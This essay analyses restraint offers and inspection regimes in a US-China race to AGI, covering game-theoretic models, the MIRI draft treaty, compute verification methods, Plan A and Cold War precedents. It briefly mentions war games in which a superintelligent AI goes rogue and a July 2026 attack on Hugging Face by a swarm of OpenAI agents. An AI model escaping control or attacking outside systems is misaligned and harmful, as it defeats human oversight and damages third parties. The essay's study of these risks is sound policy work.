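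Without inspections, a receiver that puts the chance of compliance at *p* expects a payoff of 3*p* − 5(1 − *p*) from accepting. A race would give it 1, so it accepts only if 8*p* ≥ 6, which means it must think compliance is at least 75% likely. The threshold is high because, compared with a race, the receiver gains 2 if the other side complies but loses 6 if the other side cheats undetected.

Suppose inspectors detect cheating with probability *d*. The receiver's expected payoff against a cheater is then *d* − 5(1 − *d*), or 6*d* − 5. If the receiver thinks compliance and cheating are equally likely, accepting is worth the average of 3 and 6*d* − 5, which is 3*d* − 1. This equals 1 when *d* is two thirds.

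A cheater expects a payoff of 5(1 − *d*) if its offer is accepted and can get 1 by racing openly, so it makes offers as long as *d* is below 80%.

At 70% detection, cheaters still make the offer, and the receiver still has no more than an even chance of dealing with an honest rival. The receiver accepts anyway because inspectors would probably catch a cheat before serious harm was done. Above 80%, only honest senders have a reason to make the offer, so the offer itself becomes evidence of good intentions.

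As detection improves, whether the receiver can safely accept before cheaters drop out depends on how suspicious it is. A receiver that starts with a 30% belief that the offer is sincere would need about 86% detection to accept for its own protection, and cheaters would already have dropped out at 80%. Penalties can also reverse the order. If a caught cheater got −3 instead of 0, cheating would stop being worthwhile at 50% detection, well below the level at which inspection alone could protect the receiver in the original example.

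Without inspections, a sacrifice made in advance, such as putting chips into storage, would not separate honest senders from cheaters. A cheater gains 4 from having its offer accepted, while an honest sender with the same payoffs as the receiver gains only 2, so the cheater would be willing to sacrifice more. With 50% detection, the cheater's gain falls to 1.5, and a sacrifice of 1.75 would deter the cheater but not the honest sender. Moderate inspections combined with an advance sacrifice might therefore separate the two when neither measure could alone.

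### What else the inspectors see

Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that fear of cheating cannot fully explain why states agree to so few inspections, because a state can usually show that it is complying by giving its rival enough access. In their model, if inspectors learned only whether the host was arming, some deal would always be possible without perfect detection, however tempted the host was to cheat.

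A rival that learns of a breach immediately can respond as quickly as if it had never signed the deal. Signing therefore leaves it no weaker, and both sides save the cost of arming while the deal holds.

But inspectors also learn other things, so Coe and Vaynman set two requirements for a deal. Transparency requires enough detection to deter cheating (80% in the worked example). Security requires that the inspecting side not learn so much that it would rather attack, or enter an arms race on better terms, than keep the deal.

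These requirements can rule out every possible inspection scheme. Suppose a surprise attack guided by the inspectors' findings would be worth 1 + 4*d* to the inspecting side, with the other figures unchanged. That side gets 3 from the deal, so it keeps its word only while *d* is at most 50%. At that level the receiver with an even prior would still refuse, and cheating would still be worthwhile. The two sides would race even though both would prefer mutual restraint. Inspections designed to keep the value of an attack below 3 would remove the problem.

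Iraq after the Gulf War is Coe and Vaynman's clearest case. Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams, and the United States was trying to help Saddam Hussein's opponents overthrow him. The disputed sites included the palaces where he lived. The office that concealed the weapons programmes also ran his personal security, so inspectors could not investigate one without learning about the other. Senior American officials took the obstruction as a sign that Iraq had weapons to hide. An AI power that turned away inspectors could give the same false impression if the data centre they wanted to see also served its intelligence agencies.

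Some weapons are easier to limit because rivals can count them from outside. Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships without inspections, since a battleship took years to build, usually in the open where spies could see it. They failed to limit aircraft, partly because civilian factories could quickly switch to military production. Checking the factories would have required inspectors, and Britain feared that inspectors would discover how low its military stocks had fallen.

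A very large data centre is hard to hide, but its size doesn't reveal whether the work inside is civilian or military. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe place AI in an arms control "dead zone" because its civilian and military uses are closely integrated and often identical in function, and monitoring them would expose both military and economic secrets. They propose that leading states and companies form a cartel to enforce standards, such as distinct hardware or watermarks, that would make military AI recognisable. This might make later monitoring less intrusive, but it would not by itself limit a race to AGI, since a civilian company might well build it first.

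Negotiators can sometimes ease the trade-off between verification and secrecy. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections at any time and place to enforce a ban on intermediate-range missiles, then realised that it could not accept them on its own territory. The later proposal included a sensor at a missile factory that could detect whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the technical details of permitted ones. Both sides judged this risk acceptable, and the ban became the INF Treaty. An offer to let inspectors verify a few agreed facts about a data centre may likewise be more believable than an offer to show them everything, because the host could honour it without exposing too much.

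### When power shifts

Detecting a breach is of little use if nobody can do anything about it. In the worked example, a cheater that is caught gets 0 because the other side resumes the race. Suppose instead that one country makes so much research progress during a pause that it would win any renewed race. Getting caught might then be worth 4 to that country, more than the 3 it gets from continued restraint. In that case, even certain detection would not stop it from breaking the agreement.

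A government may sign a restraint agreement sincerely and still break it later. A costly signal can show what the government wants now, but cannot bind it once its incentives change. The same commitment problem makes autonomy guarantees hard to believe.

Inspections can add a second commitment problem. A state whose inspectors learn military information about the host may no longer be able to promise credibly not to use it. Coe and Vaynman conclude that asymmetric information about arming can lead to war only if this problem is present, since the host could otherwise remove the uncertainty by allowing inspections.

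The size of the first problem depends partly on how suddenly AI changes the balance of power. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, expects superintelligence to emerge in many small steps, unevenly across fields. In that case there may be no single moment when one country becomes strong enough to ignore the other. Breaking the agreement at any one step would bring only a small advantage, and the rival would have time to respond. If AGI arrives suddenly, the final step could be worth more than all the earlier cooperation.

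Mazarr suggests that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes, but thinks there is too little trust for promises alone to be enough. He would combine them with better intelligence, protection against attack and continued investment in AI. A country that stays close to the frontier can cope if its rival turns out to have cheated. But the rival may see continued investment as preparation to cheat, and so doubt the offer of restraint.

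A deal can also limit how much power shifts before each side has to act again. For example, two countries might store chips in matching batches, each keeping enough in operation to restart if the other stops. This does not solve the problem if a small secret project can reach AGI, since it would not need the stored chips.

### RAND's first model of the race

RAND has published two formal studies of the race to AGI. The first, *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), models two countries that choose simultaneously between a baseline pace and an accelerated pace that gives less priority to reducing risk. It assumes that exactly one country will develop AGI, and that this country gets *A* while the other gets *B*. If both choose the same pace, each has a 50% chance of coming first, but if only one accelerates, the other's chance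 falls to *x*. If either accelerates, both lose *c*, which represents dangers such as misuse, loss of control of the AI or conflict between great powers.

A country that accelerates alone gains (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) from its better chance of winning and loses *c*. Abraham and colleagues leave these quantities as symbols. If, for illustration, *A* is 100, *B* is 20 and *x* is 30%, the gain is 0.2 × 80, or 16, and accelerating alone leaves the country better off only if *c* is below 16.

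| What the countries do | A country's payoff if *c* is 10 | Its payoff if *c* is 25 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Both keep to the baseline | 60 | 60 |
| It accelerates alone | 66 | 51 |
| Only its rival accelerates | 34 | 19 |
| Both accelerate | 50 | 35 |

When *c* is 10, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by accelerating, whether the other keeps to the baseline (66 instead of 60) or accelerates (50 instead of 34), so both accelerate and get 50 when they could have had 60. An inspection that proved the rival was keeping to the baseline would not change this, because a country would still do better by accelerating.

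When *c* is 25, the game becomes a coordination game with two stable outcomes. Each country does best by matching its rival, whether the rival keeps to the baseline or accelerates. An inspection offer could change the outcome here, because each country would hold back if it were confident enough that the other would too.

With these payoffs, a country that keeps to the baseline gains 9 if its rival does the same and loses 16 if the rival accelerates, so it should hold back only if it thinks the rival is at least 64% likely to hold back too. If *c* rises to 40, the required probability falls to 40%. A government that is more afraid of AGI therefore needs less trust in its rival, at least if it believes its own restraint helps prevent the danger.

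Abraham and colleagues then let the countries choose again in each round until AGI arrives. In the meantime, both earn something from ordinary AI progress. A country can keep to the baseline until the other accelerates, then accelerate permanently. This strategy can sustain cooperation even in the first column of the table, because a country that cheats gets a head start for only one round but faces the shared danger for the rest of the race.

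In this example, *c* is again 10, and a country gets 3 in each round without AGI if both countries hold back, 1 if both accelerate and 5 if it accelerates alone. Cheating is worth about 64 in total whether AGI has a 10% or an 80% chance of arriving in each round, but the value of cooperation falls from 87 at 10% to about 61 at 80%. An agreement that holds when AGI seems distant can therefore fail when it seems close, which fits the Intelligence Rising facilitators' experience that early agreements went better than late ones.

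The threat to accelerate in response works only if each country finds out what the other is doing, so verification matters more in the repeated game than when countries choose only once. Abraham and colleagues also find that cooperation is easier when the prize for coming first is smaller and when a careful approach brings good returns before AGI. Governments might influence both, for example by agreeing to share AGI's benefits. But the main condition Abraham and colleagues give for cooperation is a shared belief that the dangers of acceleration outweigh the advantage of coming first.

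### RAND's model of sabotage

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) begins with a single prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China. Mutual cooperation would produce the most economic growth, but the dominant equilibrium is for each country to sabotage the other.

Root then adds repeated play, the possibility of a preemptive strike, and "wonder weapons" that might come from AGI breakthroughs. Each addition makes competition and instability worse. Abraham and colleagues, by contrast, find that repeated play can sustain cooperation. It may help only while both countries remain strong enough to punish a breach, and a wonder weapon could give one of them an advantage in every later round.

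Cooperation becomes possible when Root includes dangers that accumulate for both countries, such as misuse, misaligned AI or the spread of dangerous systems. These could support a nonproliferation agreement. Shared danger is therefore the main route to restraint in both RAND studies, but a government has to recognise the danger before it can affect the government's choices.

Inspection is also riskier if sabotage is the normal alternative to cooperation. A list of data centres and their power supplies would help a rival check a compute cap, but it would also help a saboteur. Coe and Vaynman's security requirement would be harder to meet in Root's world than in one where countries only try to outpace each other.

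### Objections to the models

The payoffs in all these models are assumptions, and changing them can change the game. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a forum post, disputes the usual comparison with nuclear weapons. Building nuclear weapons may be a prisoner's dilemma, because a country that builds alone can exploit its rival and both waste money if both build, but using them is a different game. Building AGI and deploying it may also need separate models, since a country might want a rival to believe it could deploy AGI even if it doesn't want to.

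Abraham and colleagues assume that the shared danger is the same whether one country accelerates or both do. This is particularly important for restraint offers because it means a country that holds back alone gains no safety. If the second country's acceleration added more than 16 to the danger in the illustrative figures, a country would do better to hold back even when its rival did not. The assumption may be reasonable if a single careless project is enough to cause a catastrophe, but it is less convincing if every additional project brings another chance of an accident. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, and also that the second country to develop AGI might benefit from the first one's work.

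States are not single actors, either. The first RAND model assumes that governments guide their companies' choices, but American governments in the Intelligence Rising exercises often could not. A president's costly signal may therefore reveal nothing about what a company, or the next president, will do.

Coe and Vaynman also treat each state as one player, but their account of the missile talks shows why this can mislead. Soviet political leaders came to believe that their military opposed inspections mainly to hide its own waste and incompetence. The balance of power had not changed, but the politicians no longer accepted the military's view of what inspectors might reveal. Political change may sometimes help an offer in this way. Jane Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), as New Books Network summarises it, argues that the uncertainty created by leadership transitions or social unrest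 can make arms control possible. In Intelligence Rising, by contrast, American elections mostly disrupted agreements.

Finally, Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries see the same risks and rewards. According to Mazarr, American officials and AI leaders believe they are ahead and can stay ahead, while most reports suggest that Chinese experts see a more gradual competition in which using AI widely matters as much as having the best model. Karl Mueller, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, adds that stability depends on what leaders believe AGI can do, even if they are wrong.

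A difference in beliefs can prevent cooperation even if only one country wants to race. Suppose both governments put the shared danger at 10 and *x* at 30%, but Washington thinks coming first is worth 80 more than coming second and Beijing thinks it is worth only 30 more. Washington then expects to gain 16 by accelerating alone, which outweighs the danger, while Beijing expects to gain only 6, which does not. Beijing would hold back if it expected Washington to do the same, but it has no reason to expect that. As in the "Optimal China" exercise, inspections would not remove Washington's reason to race.

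## Treaty drafts and studies of whether compliance could be checked

Game theorists can assume that inspectors catch 70% of cheats, and an exercise facilitator can rule that an inspectorate exists as soon as two teams agree to set one up. Real governments would first have to find the chips, let inspectors in and install equipment, some of which engineers are still developing. An offer of restraint can therefore fail even when both sides want the deal, because neither can show in time that it is complying.

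In November 2025, Aaron Scher and three colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that wants governments to halt work on superintelligence, published a draft treaty titled *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It gives numbers for terms that players usually leave vague, although the four regard most of the numbers as guesses that need more study.

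### The limits in the MIRI draft

The draft would create a coalition led by the United States and China, which would at first be the only members of its Executive Council. The Council would approve challenge inspections, and its proactive decisions would require consensus. A rival would want to be sure that a host could not use the consensus rule to keep inspectors out of a suspect site.

Three limits apply to training compute. The last column of the table shows how long 16 H100s, a widely used AI chip, would take to reach each limit running at 40% of their top speed (about 10¹⁵ operations a second per chip).

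| Limit | FLOP | What happens above it | Time for 16 H100s |
|---|---:|---|---:|
| Monitored Threshold | 10²² | Training needs approval and monitoring | 18 days |
| Strict Post-training Threshold | 10²³ | Ban on further training of an existing model | 6 months |
| Strict Threshold | 10²⁴ | Ban on any training run | 5 years |

A developer planning a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would have to report it in advance and give the coalition's technical staff supervised access to all the code and data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing.

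Developers had already passed the ceiling when the draft came out. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025, was trained with 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and they count between 50 and 100 existing models above 10²⁴. Many of these can be downloaded by anyone, so the draft limits how much further training they can receive rather than whether people can use them. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 also set limits below existing levels, and required the United States and other naval powers to scrap dozens of large warships.

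Each country would have 120 days to find every group of chips with more capacity than 16 H100s, move it to a declared site and register it. It would then update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Smaller groups could stay where they are without monitoring, as long as nobody linked them together or used them for banned training.

### How much margin the cap leaves

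The largest unmonitored cluster would have 16 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second. At 40% use, it would perform about 2 × 10²³ operations a year and take five years to reach the ceiling. Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 H100s would need only about a week to perform 10²² FLOP, compared with 18 days in the table. Their figure requires the chips to run at full speed, or to use less precise arithmetic that H100s perform about twice as fast. At the rate they estimate, the cluster would reach the ceiling in two years.

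Either margin is probably enough to deal with a hobbyist or a small company, but a government could use more than one cluster. Five clusters of the permitted size, with 80 chips in total, would reach the ceiling in a year and cost about $2.5 million at 2025 prices. About 950 chips would reach it in a month. The draft forbids combining clusters in this way, but enforcing that rule would depend on detecting violations. A country that declared a million chips and hid another 10,000 could use the hidden chips to pass the ceiling in three days.

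That would be a breach, though not necessarily a disaster. Scher and his colleagues set the cap below the level they expect to be dangerous, while admitting that nobody knows where the danger begins. If it began at 10²⁶ FLOP (an invented figure), the 10,000 hidden chips would need more than nine months to get there, which would give the rival's intelligence agencies some chance of finding them. A cap at 10²⁶ would provide no such warning. But the low cap also stops many training runs that are probably harmless, which gives a government more reason to refuse the offer.

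The margin is smallest for models that already exist. A legal, unmonitored cluster could exceed the limit on further training in six months, and its owner could start from a model that had taken far more than 10²⁴ FLOP to build.

### Better algorithms weaken the cap

Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the amount required has fallen by a factor of three each year. If that trend holds, a training run at the ceiling in August 2026 could match one that used 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP a year earlier, the amount they give for DeepSeek-V3.

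The invented danger level of 10²⁶ is 100 times the ceiling of 10²⁴. If the compute requirement falls by a factor of three each year, that gap closes in a little over four years. To keep the same control over what people can build, the coalition would also have to lower the limit on unmonitored clusters from 16 chips to about five after one year, and to less than one after three. Scher and his colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers and think it would be wrong to try.

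Progress can also come suddenly. The transformer, the design behind most current language models, reduced the computation required by an estimated factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of ordinary progress. Another advance of that size could leave a cap much too high before governments could renegotiate it.

These estimates come from a period when researchers had plenty of chips. Some discoveries depend on large experiments, so a cap would probably slow algorithmic progress too, though it is hard to say how much. The draft bans research that advances frontier AI and allows monitored training runs to use only techniques on an approved list, so it doesn't rely on this slowdown. If inspectors find an unfamiliar method in the code, they have evidence of banned research. A player who offers a ten-year compute cap with no limits on research is offering a much weaker restriction than it seems.

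### What each method of checking shows and exposes

Baker and colleagues identify six largely independent ways to verify an agreement: security features in the chips, two kinds of monitoring device attached to them, whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence. Most would work better if inspectors started with a list of chips, which would come from declarations, supply-chain records and site visits.

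When a country declares its computing power, inspectors have a claim to test and the country's rival learns where that computing power is. Governments could exchange rough declarations within weeks, but the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) cautions that self-reporting does not replace outside oversight. A government may not even know what computing power it has. In *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo points out that smuggling could leave China unable to account for all its own chips. Washington would then suspect a secret project, and an honest Chinese government would have no way to disprove it.

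Supply-chain records can show that chips are missing from a declaration. A few companies already hold most of these records, since one manufacturer, TSMC in Taiwan, makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips, according to the United Nations. Matching the records to sites would probably take months. Sharing them would expose customers and production plans, and they would reveal little about chips that had changed hands several times. Taiwan would also have to cooperate, and the MIRI draft suggests that it accept inspections without being a party to the treaty, as it does for its nuclear facilities.

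Site visits need no new technology and could begin within weeks of an agreement on access. Inspectors can compare the chips in a building with the register, but they also learn about the building's layout and security. They can't tell from a count what the chips were used for the day before.

Chips that reported how they were being used could allow compliance to be checked with fewer visits. Some of the necessary security features are already common, but Scher and colleagues consider remote reporting an early-stage technology and would begin by keeping inspectors on site. Each side would also have to trust reports from chips that the other side might have designed or altered. Replacing the world's chips with more suitable ones would probably take years.

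Several designs from 2026 do not require trust in the rival's chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes putting network taps, which read the traffic on a cable, on every data connection between a cluster and the outside world. The taps would compute hashes, short codes that change if anyone alters the data. An auditor could later demand some of the original data and check it against the hashes. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* describes a related design in which computers with no outside connection examine random samples of the records. The host exposes less of its work than it would if inspectors had free access, which eases the trade-off between transparency and security.

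Network taps look affordable, at least around the edge of a data centre, where Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* puts their initial cost at less than 0.01% of the data centre's. Monitoring traffic between the chips inside is harder. According to Cankaya's *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, researchers had mostly agreed on what a first working version should do but were still finalising their technical papers. In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, Amodo asks governments and companies which claims they most want to check, such as whether a data centre is running a model that has passed agreed tests. Engineers can't finish some of the tools until negotiators decide the rules.

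*Introducing Plan A* estimates that the necessary monitoring technology is one to two years away, which seems optimistic. Friedman notes that the plan's own assessment lists core work on physical inspection and large-scale monitoring as not started or not on track. IFP, an American think tank, recommends building hardware test sites and a fully verifiable data centre, which suggests that neither is ready for use in a treaty. Sensors that measure power or heat reveal less about the host's work, but they are probably better at confirming that chips are off than at identifying what running chips are doing.

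None of these devices can find a site that is missing from the register. Governments would look for such sites with satellites, intercepted communications and spies, as they do now. These methods work best on very large data centres and might miss a few hundred chips in an ordinary building. They don't require the host to give its rival access to anything, although a government that accuses the host of cheating may have to reveal how it knows.

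Checking compliance with limits on research depends mainly on people. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance frontier AI, so inspectors could plausibly keep track of many of them. Interviews could begin within weeks and might uncover a project that uses few chips, but they could also expose military or commercial secrets and put researchers under pressure from their own government. Legal protection for whistleblowers would take longer to set up, and someone in a secret state project would have to believe the protection was real.

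Several weak methods can be fairly strong when combined. Suppose each of the six approaches has a 30% chance of detecting a hidden project within a year. If they are independent, any three together have a 66% chance and all six have an 88% chance. In the earlier worked example, an undecided rival needed a detection chance of about 67% to accept an offer, and cheats stopped making offers only above 80%. Interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence could contribute soon, while the three approaches that depend on chips and devices need more work. An agreement signed today might therefore be barely acceptable to the rival and still not deter a cheat. The combined chance of detection could also be lower than these figures, because a government that organised its deception centrally might defeat several methods at once.

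There is still a reasonable case for optimism about verification if governments start early. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) describes workable approaches even under deliberately pessimistic technical and political assumptions. It also argues that research and policy changes now would reduce the cost and security worries of later agreements.

### Checks that fit inside a crisis

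A turn in Intelligence Rising covers two years, which is long enough to register the chips and perhaps install the first taps, but the players have only minutes to write the terms. Other exercises leave governments much less time. RAND's Robot Insurgency allows a week between its two turns, and "Optimal China" began about nine months before superintelligence. Registering chips under the MIRI draft would take nearly half of those nine months, and the monitoring technology would probably not be ready in time.

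Kokotajlo says his group has run about 100 war games, and in many of them, though not most, the United States and China agreed to something as drastic as unplugging their data centres. By then it was often too late, because a superintelligent AI had already gone rogue. A shutdown is easier to check than a limit, since inspectors at a known site only have to confirm that the chips are off. But it would stop useful AI services, and RAND's participants doubted that the United States could carry out a large shutdown.

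Milder offers could also take effect quickly. Friedman suggests that the two countries notify each other of certain activities, set up crisis hotlines and allow managed access to declared civilian clusters. Kokotajlo proposes an American rule that AI companies use only 20% of their computing budgets for research and training, down from perhaps half now, and use the rest to serve customers. He tentatively guesses that this would slow progress by 25% to 50%. Regulators could enforce the rule without studying the code, because they would only need to know the general kind of work each data centre was doing. If Washington offered the same limit to Beijing, Chinese inspectors would need a way to check how American companies divided their computing, but would not need to see how they train their models.

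### Plan A and who keeps the lead

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* imagines that governments act before the crisis leaves them too little time. The group presents this scenario, Plan A, as a recommendation rather than a prediction. In this scenario, the American and Chinese governments act decisively and delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Kokotajlo explains that AI continues to improve at roughly its historical pace, but the deal bans an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly develop ever better successors.

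Under the plan, both countries declare their chips and let each other inspect the sites. Data centres that serve customers keep the customers' work private. Data centres that train models publish their logs, so that anyone can see how developers built the models and other companies can catch up. If the deal breaks down, each country can destroy the data centres the other has built since signing.

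In *Introducing Plan A*, Scott Alexander, who helped write the scenario, says the team expects to trace 98.5% of existing chips and calculates that a secret project using the remaining 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. Scher and colleagues object that the danger depends on the absolute number of hidden chips as well as their share of the total. Plan A can tolerate more hidden chips partly because its legal AI projects keep advancing, so a small secret project has more to catch up with. But *Additional research for Plan A* acknowledges substantial uncertainty about covert projects, and many on the team had different intuitions about them. A government should therefore not rely on the estimate of a decade.

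Friedman's main objection is that Washington and Beijing may find no division of the lead that suits both. This would hold even if inspectors found every chip, because detecting violations can't give a country a reason to keep accepting a rule as the balance of power changes.

Friedman also disputes Alexander's description of the deal as "trustless", because each country would still have to trust the other's original declaration, the monitoring hardware, the inspectors and whoever settled disputes. According to Friedman, the plan's drafters individually give it a 3% to 15% chance of happening, and they estimate a chance of about 48% that the agreement would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years.

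The best reply is that both countries' alternatives to a deal may be worse than they now believe. Kokotajlo argues that China will probably realise eventually that its shortage of computing power will keep it behind. If Chinese leaders also expect superintelligence within a few years, even a six-month American lead could be intolerable, and a tie would be a clear improvement. Alexander thinks safe, powerful AI could create a surplus large enough to satisfy everyone. An American president who saw a high risk of losing control of AI could reasonably give up some of the lead to get a share of that surplus more safely.

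This answers the part of Friedman's objection about China better than the part about the United States. Kokotajlo thinks the United States is probably more likely than China to refuse, because a country in the lead can persuade itself that the situation is fine. A surplus also would not reassure officials who care mainly about relative power, because a state can become much richer and still fear a rival that has caught up with it.

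The plan to destroy new data centres gives the leading country some protection. If the deal failed, both countries would return to roughly the computing power they had when they signed it, and the United States would probably recover much of its advantage in chips. Chinese companies would keep whatever they had learned from years of published American research, so the United States would not recover its advantage in knowledge. Friedman adds that vulnerable data centres could encourage a first strike, especially during a false alarm.

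A failed deal could also make the next race more dangerous. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* warns that countries would have more computing power, so a race to superintelligence could go much faster. They would also have better software. Companies must publish new algorithms even if governments then ban their use, and the paper points out that a defector could gain a large advantage almost immediately by using the banned ones. Destroying data centres would slow a defector down but would not remove those algorithms.

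How much this matters depends on how dangerous the race would have been without a deal. For someone who considers extinction almost certain, a faster race adds little risk. Someone who puts the risk at 10%, and thinks a shortage of chips would have prevented an intelligence explosion, has much more to lose from a deal that fails. Friedman would start with narrow obligations, limited inspections and concessions that either side can reverse. A leader could accept these without giving up its lead, but they would leave most of the race to AGI unrestricted.

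## Restraint offers made by real governments and companies

Governments were offering inspection and restraint during the Cold War, long before AGI was a concern. In 1955 the United States proposed inspections without proposing any limit on weapons. The Soviet Union, by contrast, stopped its nuclear tests in 1985 and let American scientists set up monitors near the test site about a year later.

### Open Skies

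At a summit in Geneva on 21 July 1955, President Dwight Eisenhower proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union give each other complete plans of their military installations and let each other photograph them from the air. Each side would then have a better chance of spotting preparations for a surprise attack, and neither would have to give up any bombers.

Nikita Khrushchev, the head of the Soviet Communist Party, told Eisenhower the same day that he regarded the plan as spying. He had a point. The terms were equal, but Soviet officials could already learn a lot about American bases and factories from maps, newspapers and congressional hearings, while American officials knew very little about the Soviet interior. Aerial photographs would also have shown American bomber crews where to aim, so the plan did not meet Coe and Vaynman's security requirement.

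Secrecy also hid Soviet weakness. American analysts greatly overestimated the Soviet long-range bomber fleet. Accurate photographs would have reassured American officials, but they would also have shown how far behind the Soviet Union was.

The Soviet Union never accepted the Open Skies offer that Eisenhower made at the 1955 Geneva summit, but the United States photographed Soviet territory anyway. Eisenhower had approved the U-2 spy plane eight months before the summit, and it began flying over the Soviet Union in July 1956. Its photographs helped to show that the feared bomber fleet did not exist. Moscow lost much of its secrecy despite refusing the offer, and got no flights over the United States in return. Similarly, if satellites will find a state's largest data centres anyway, refusing AI inspectors protects less than it seems to.

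NATO members and former Warsaw Pact countries signed the Open Skies Treaty in 1992, after the fear of attack had faded. The United States left it in 2020 and Russia in 2021.

### The Soviet test moratorium

In July 1985 Mikhail Gorbachev announced that the Soviet Union would stop testing nuclear weapons on 6 August, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima. The pause would last until the end of the year, and longer if the United States joined it. The United States did not join, but Gorbachev extended the pause several times.

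Ronald Reagan's administration treated the Soviet offer to stop nuclear testing largely as propaganda. Officials pointed out that the Soviet Union had just finished a busy round of tests, so it gave up little by stopping. They doubted American instruments could detect small explosions. They also wanted to keep testing new warheads.

In May 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, a private American environmental group, tried to address the doubts about detection by agreeing with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to put seismic stations near both countries' main test sites. By July, American scientists had instruments running in Kazakhstan, roughly 200 km from the Soviet site near Semipalatinsk. They learned how well the local rock carries vibrations, which affects how small an explosion distant instruments can detect. The Soviet Union gained some evidence of its good faith while revealing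 little, since a seismometer can record the time and approximate size of an explosion but not the design of the bomb.

The stations arrived almost a year into the pause and did not cover the other Soviet test site, in the Arctic. They also depended on the host's goodwill. When Soviet testing resumed, the Soviet authorities had the Americans switch off their instruments during the tests.

The Soviet Union resumed nuclear testing in February 1987, after the first American test of the year. It had gone more than 18 months without testing while the United States continued, so the offer failed in its main aim. The offer did have some effect on American politics. In 1986 the House of Representatives voted to restrict American testing, although the restriction did not become law. In 1988 the two governments measured explosions at each other's test sites, which helped them settle how to verify an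 older treaty limiting the size of tests. It is hard to say how much the private project contributed to this.

The monitors could show whether the Soviet Union was testing, but they could not address the American wish to test. This left Moscow in much the same position as the Chinese team in "Optimal China".

The American complaint about timing would also apply to AI. A company that has just finished a large training run can announce a pause and lose almost nothing for the first few months, because it needs that time to study and sell the new model. A rival should learn more from the second extension of the pause than from the announcement, because by then the company is giving up work it would otherwise have done.

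### What Anthropic and OpenAI promised

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay calling on the AI industry to slow down. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* describes his three proposed steps. First, Anthropic would give independent evaluators employee-level access to its systems, whatever its competitors did. Second, companies in democratic countries would coordinate on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, with governments involved where necessary. The third step was coordination with authoritarian governments, which Amodei expected to be considerably harder.

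The essay was about slowing down, but the only commitment Anthropic made on its own was an offer to be inspected. It could keep that promise and still train models as fast as before. Within hours, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company would adopt the same practice.

Players of Intelligence Rising rarely made audits a priority, but here two rivals volunteered for them on the same day. An accident in July probably helped. A swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and Amodei cited the attack in his essay. Avin and colleagues had found that players cooperated more easily after a major accident.

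Anthropic may also have had a commercial motive. TheWrap's *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI* notes that the company was preparing to go public at a target valuation of $2 trillion. Carolina Milanesi, an industry analyst, said that investors were being asked to pay for Anthropic's credibility on safety and that the essay reinforced it. An offer made for commercial reasons can still be sincere, but the company has more reason to keep the parts that investors can see than to keep the rest.

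President Trump dismissed Amodei's concerns, telling reporters that "whoever wins with AI wins". But later in September he presented a voluntary accord with six technology companies. The companies pledged to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). That is weaker than a promise of employee-level access, a difference that mattered when OpenAI published its plans.

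### Anthropic's evaluators

Anthropic named its first partner, the consulting firm Accenture, six days after the essay. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes embedded evaluators as people who can watch models take shape in training, follow the decisions about them and speak directly to staff. It also concedes that no standards yet exist for what evaluators should see or how they should report it. The two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of evaluation over five years. That is a lot of money for evaluation, but it also gives Accenture a large business interest in staying on good terms with the company it evaluates.

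The more substantial step came on 15 October, when Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, had begun to receive employee-like access. Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* gives the terms. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Anthropic cannot veto their findings on risks, incidents and practices, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR can challenge publicly without revealing the redacted material.

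Anthropic is developing three tiers of access for evaluators. In the lowest, they carry out narrow investigations and need the company's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in that tier. METR has more access than SecureBio and, so far, more than Accenture. Reuters reported earlier that both Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what reviewers could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets.

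METR has since published two reviews of Anthropic's August risk report, one on misalignment, dated 20 October, and one on the automation of AI research, dated 5 November. They are weak evidence that the September pledge changed anything, because METR had already been reviewing Anthropic's reports for a year. But the second showed that inspection can hurt the company that allows it. The review prompted worry about how close the leading companies are to having AI build its own successors, and calls for new regulation of the practice.

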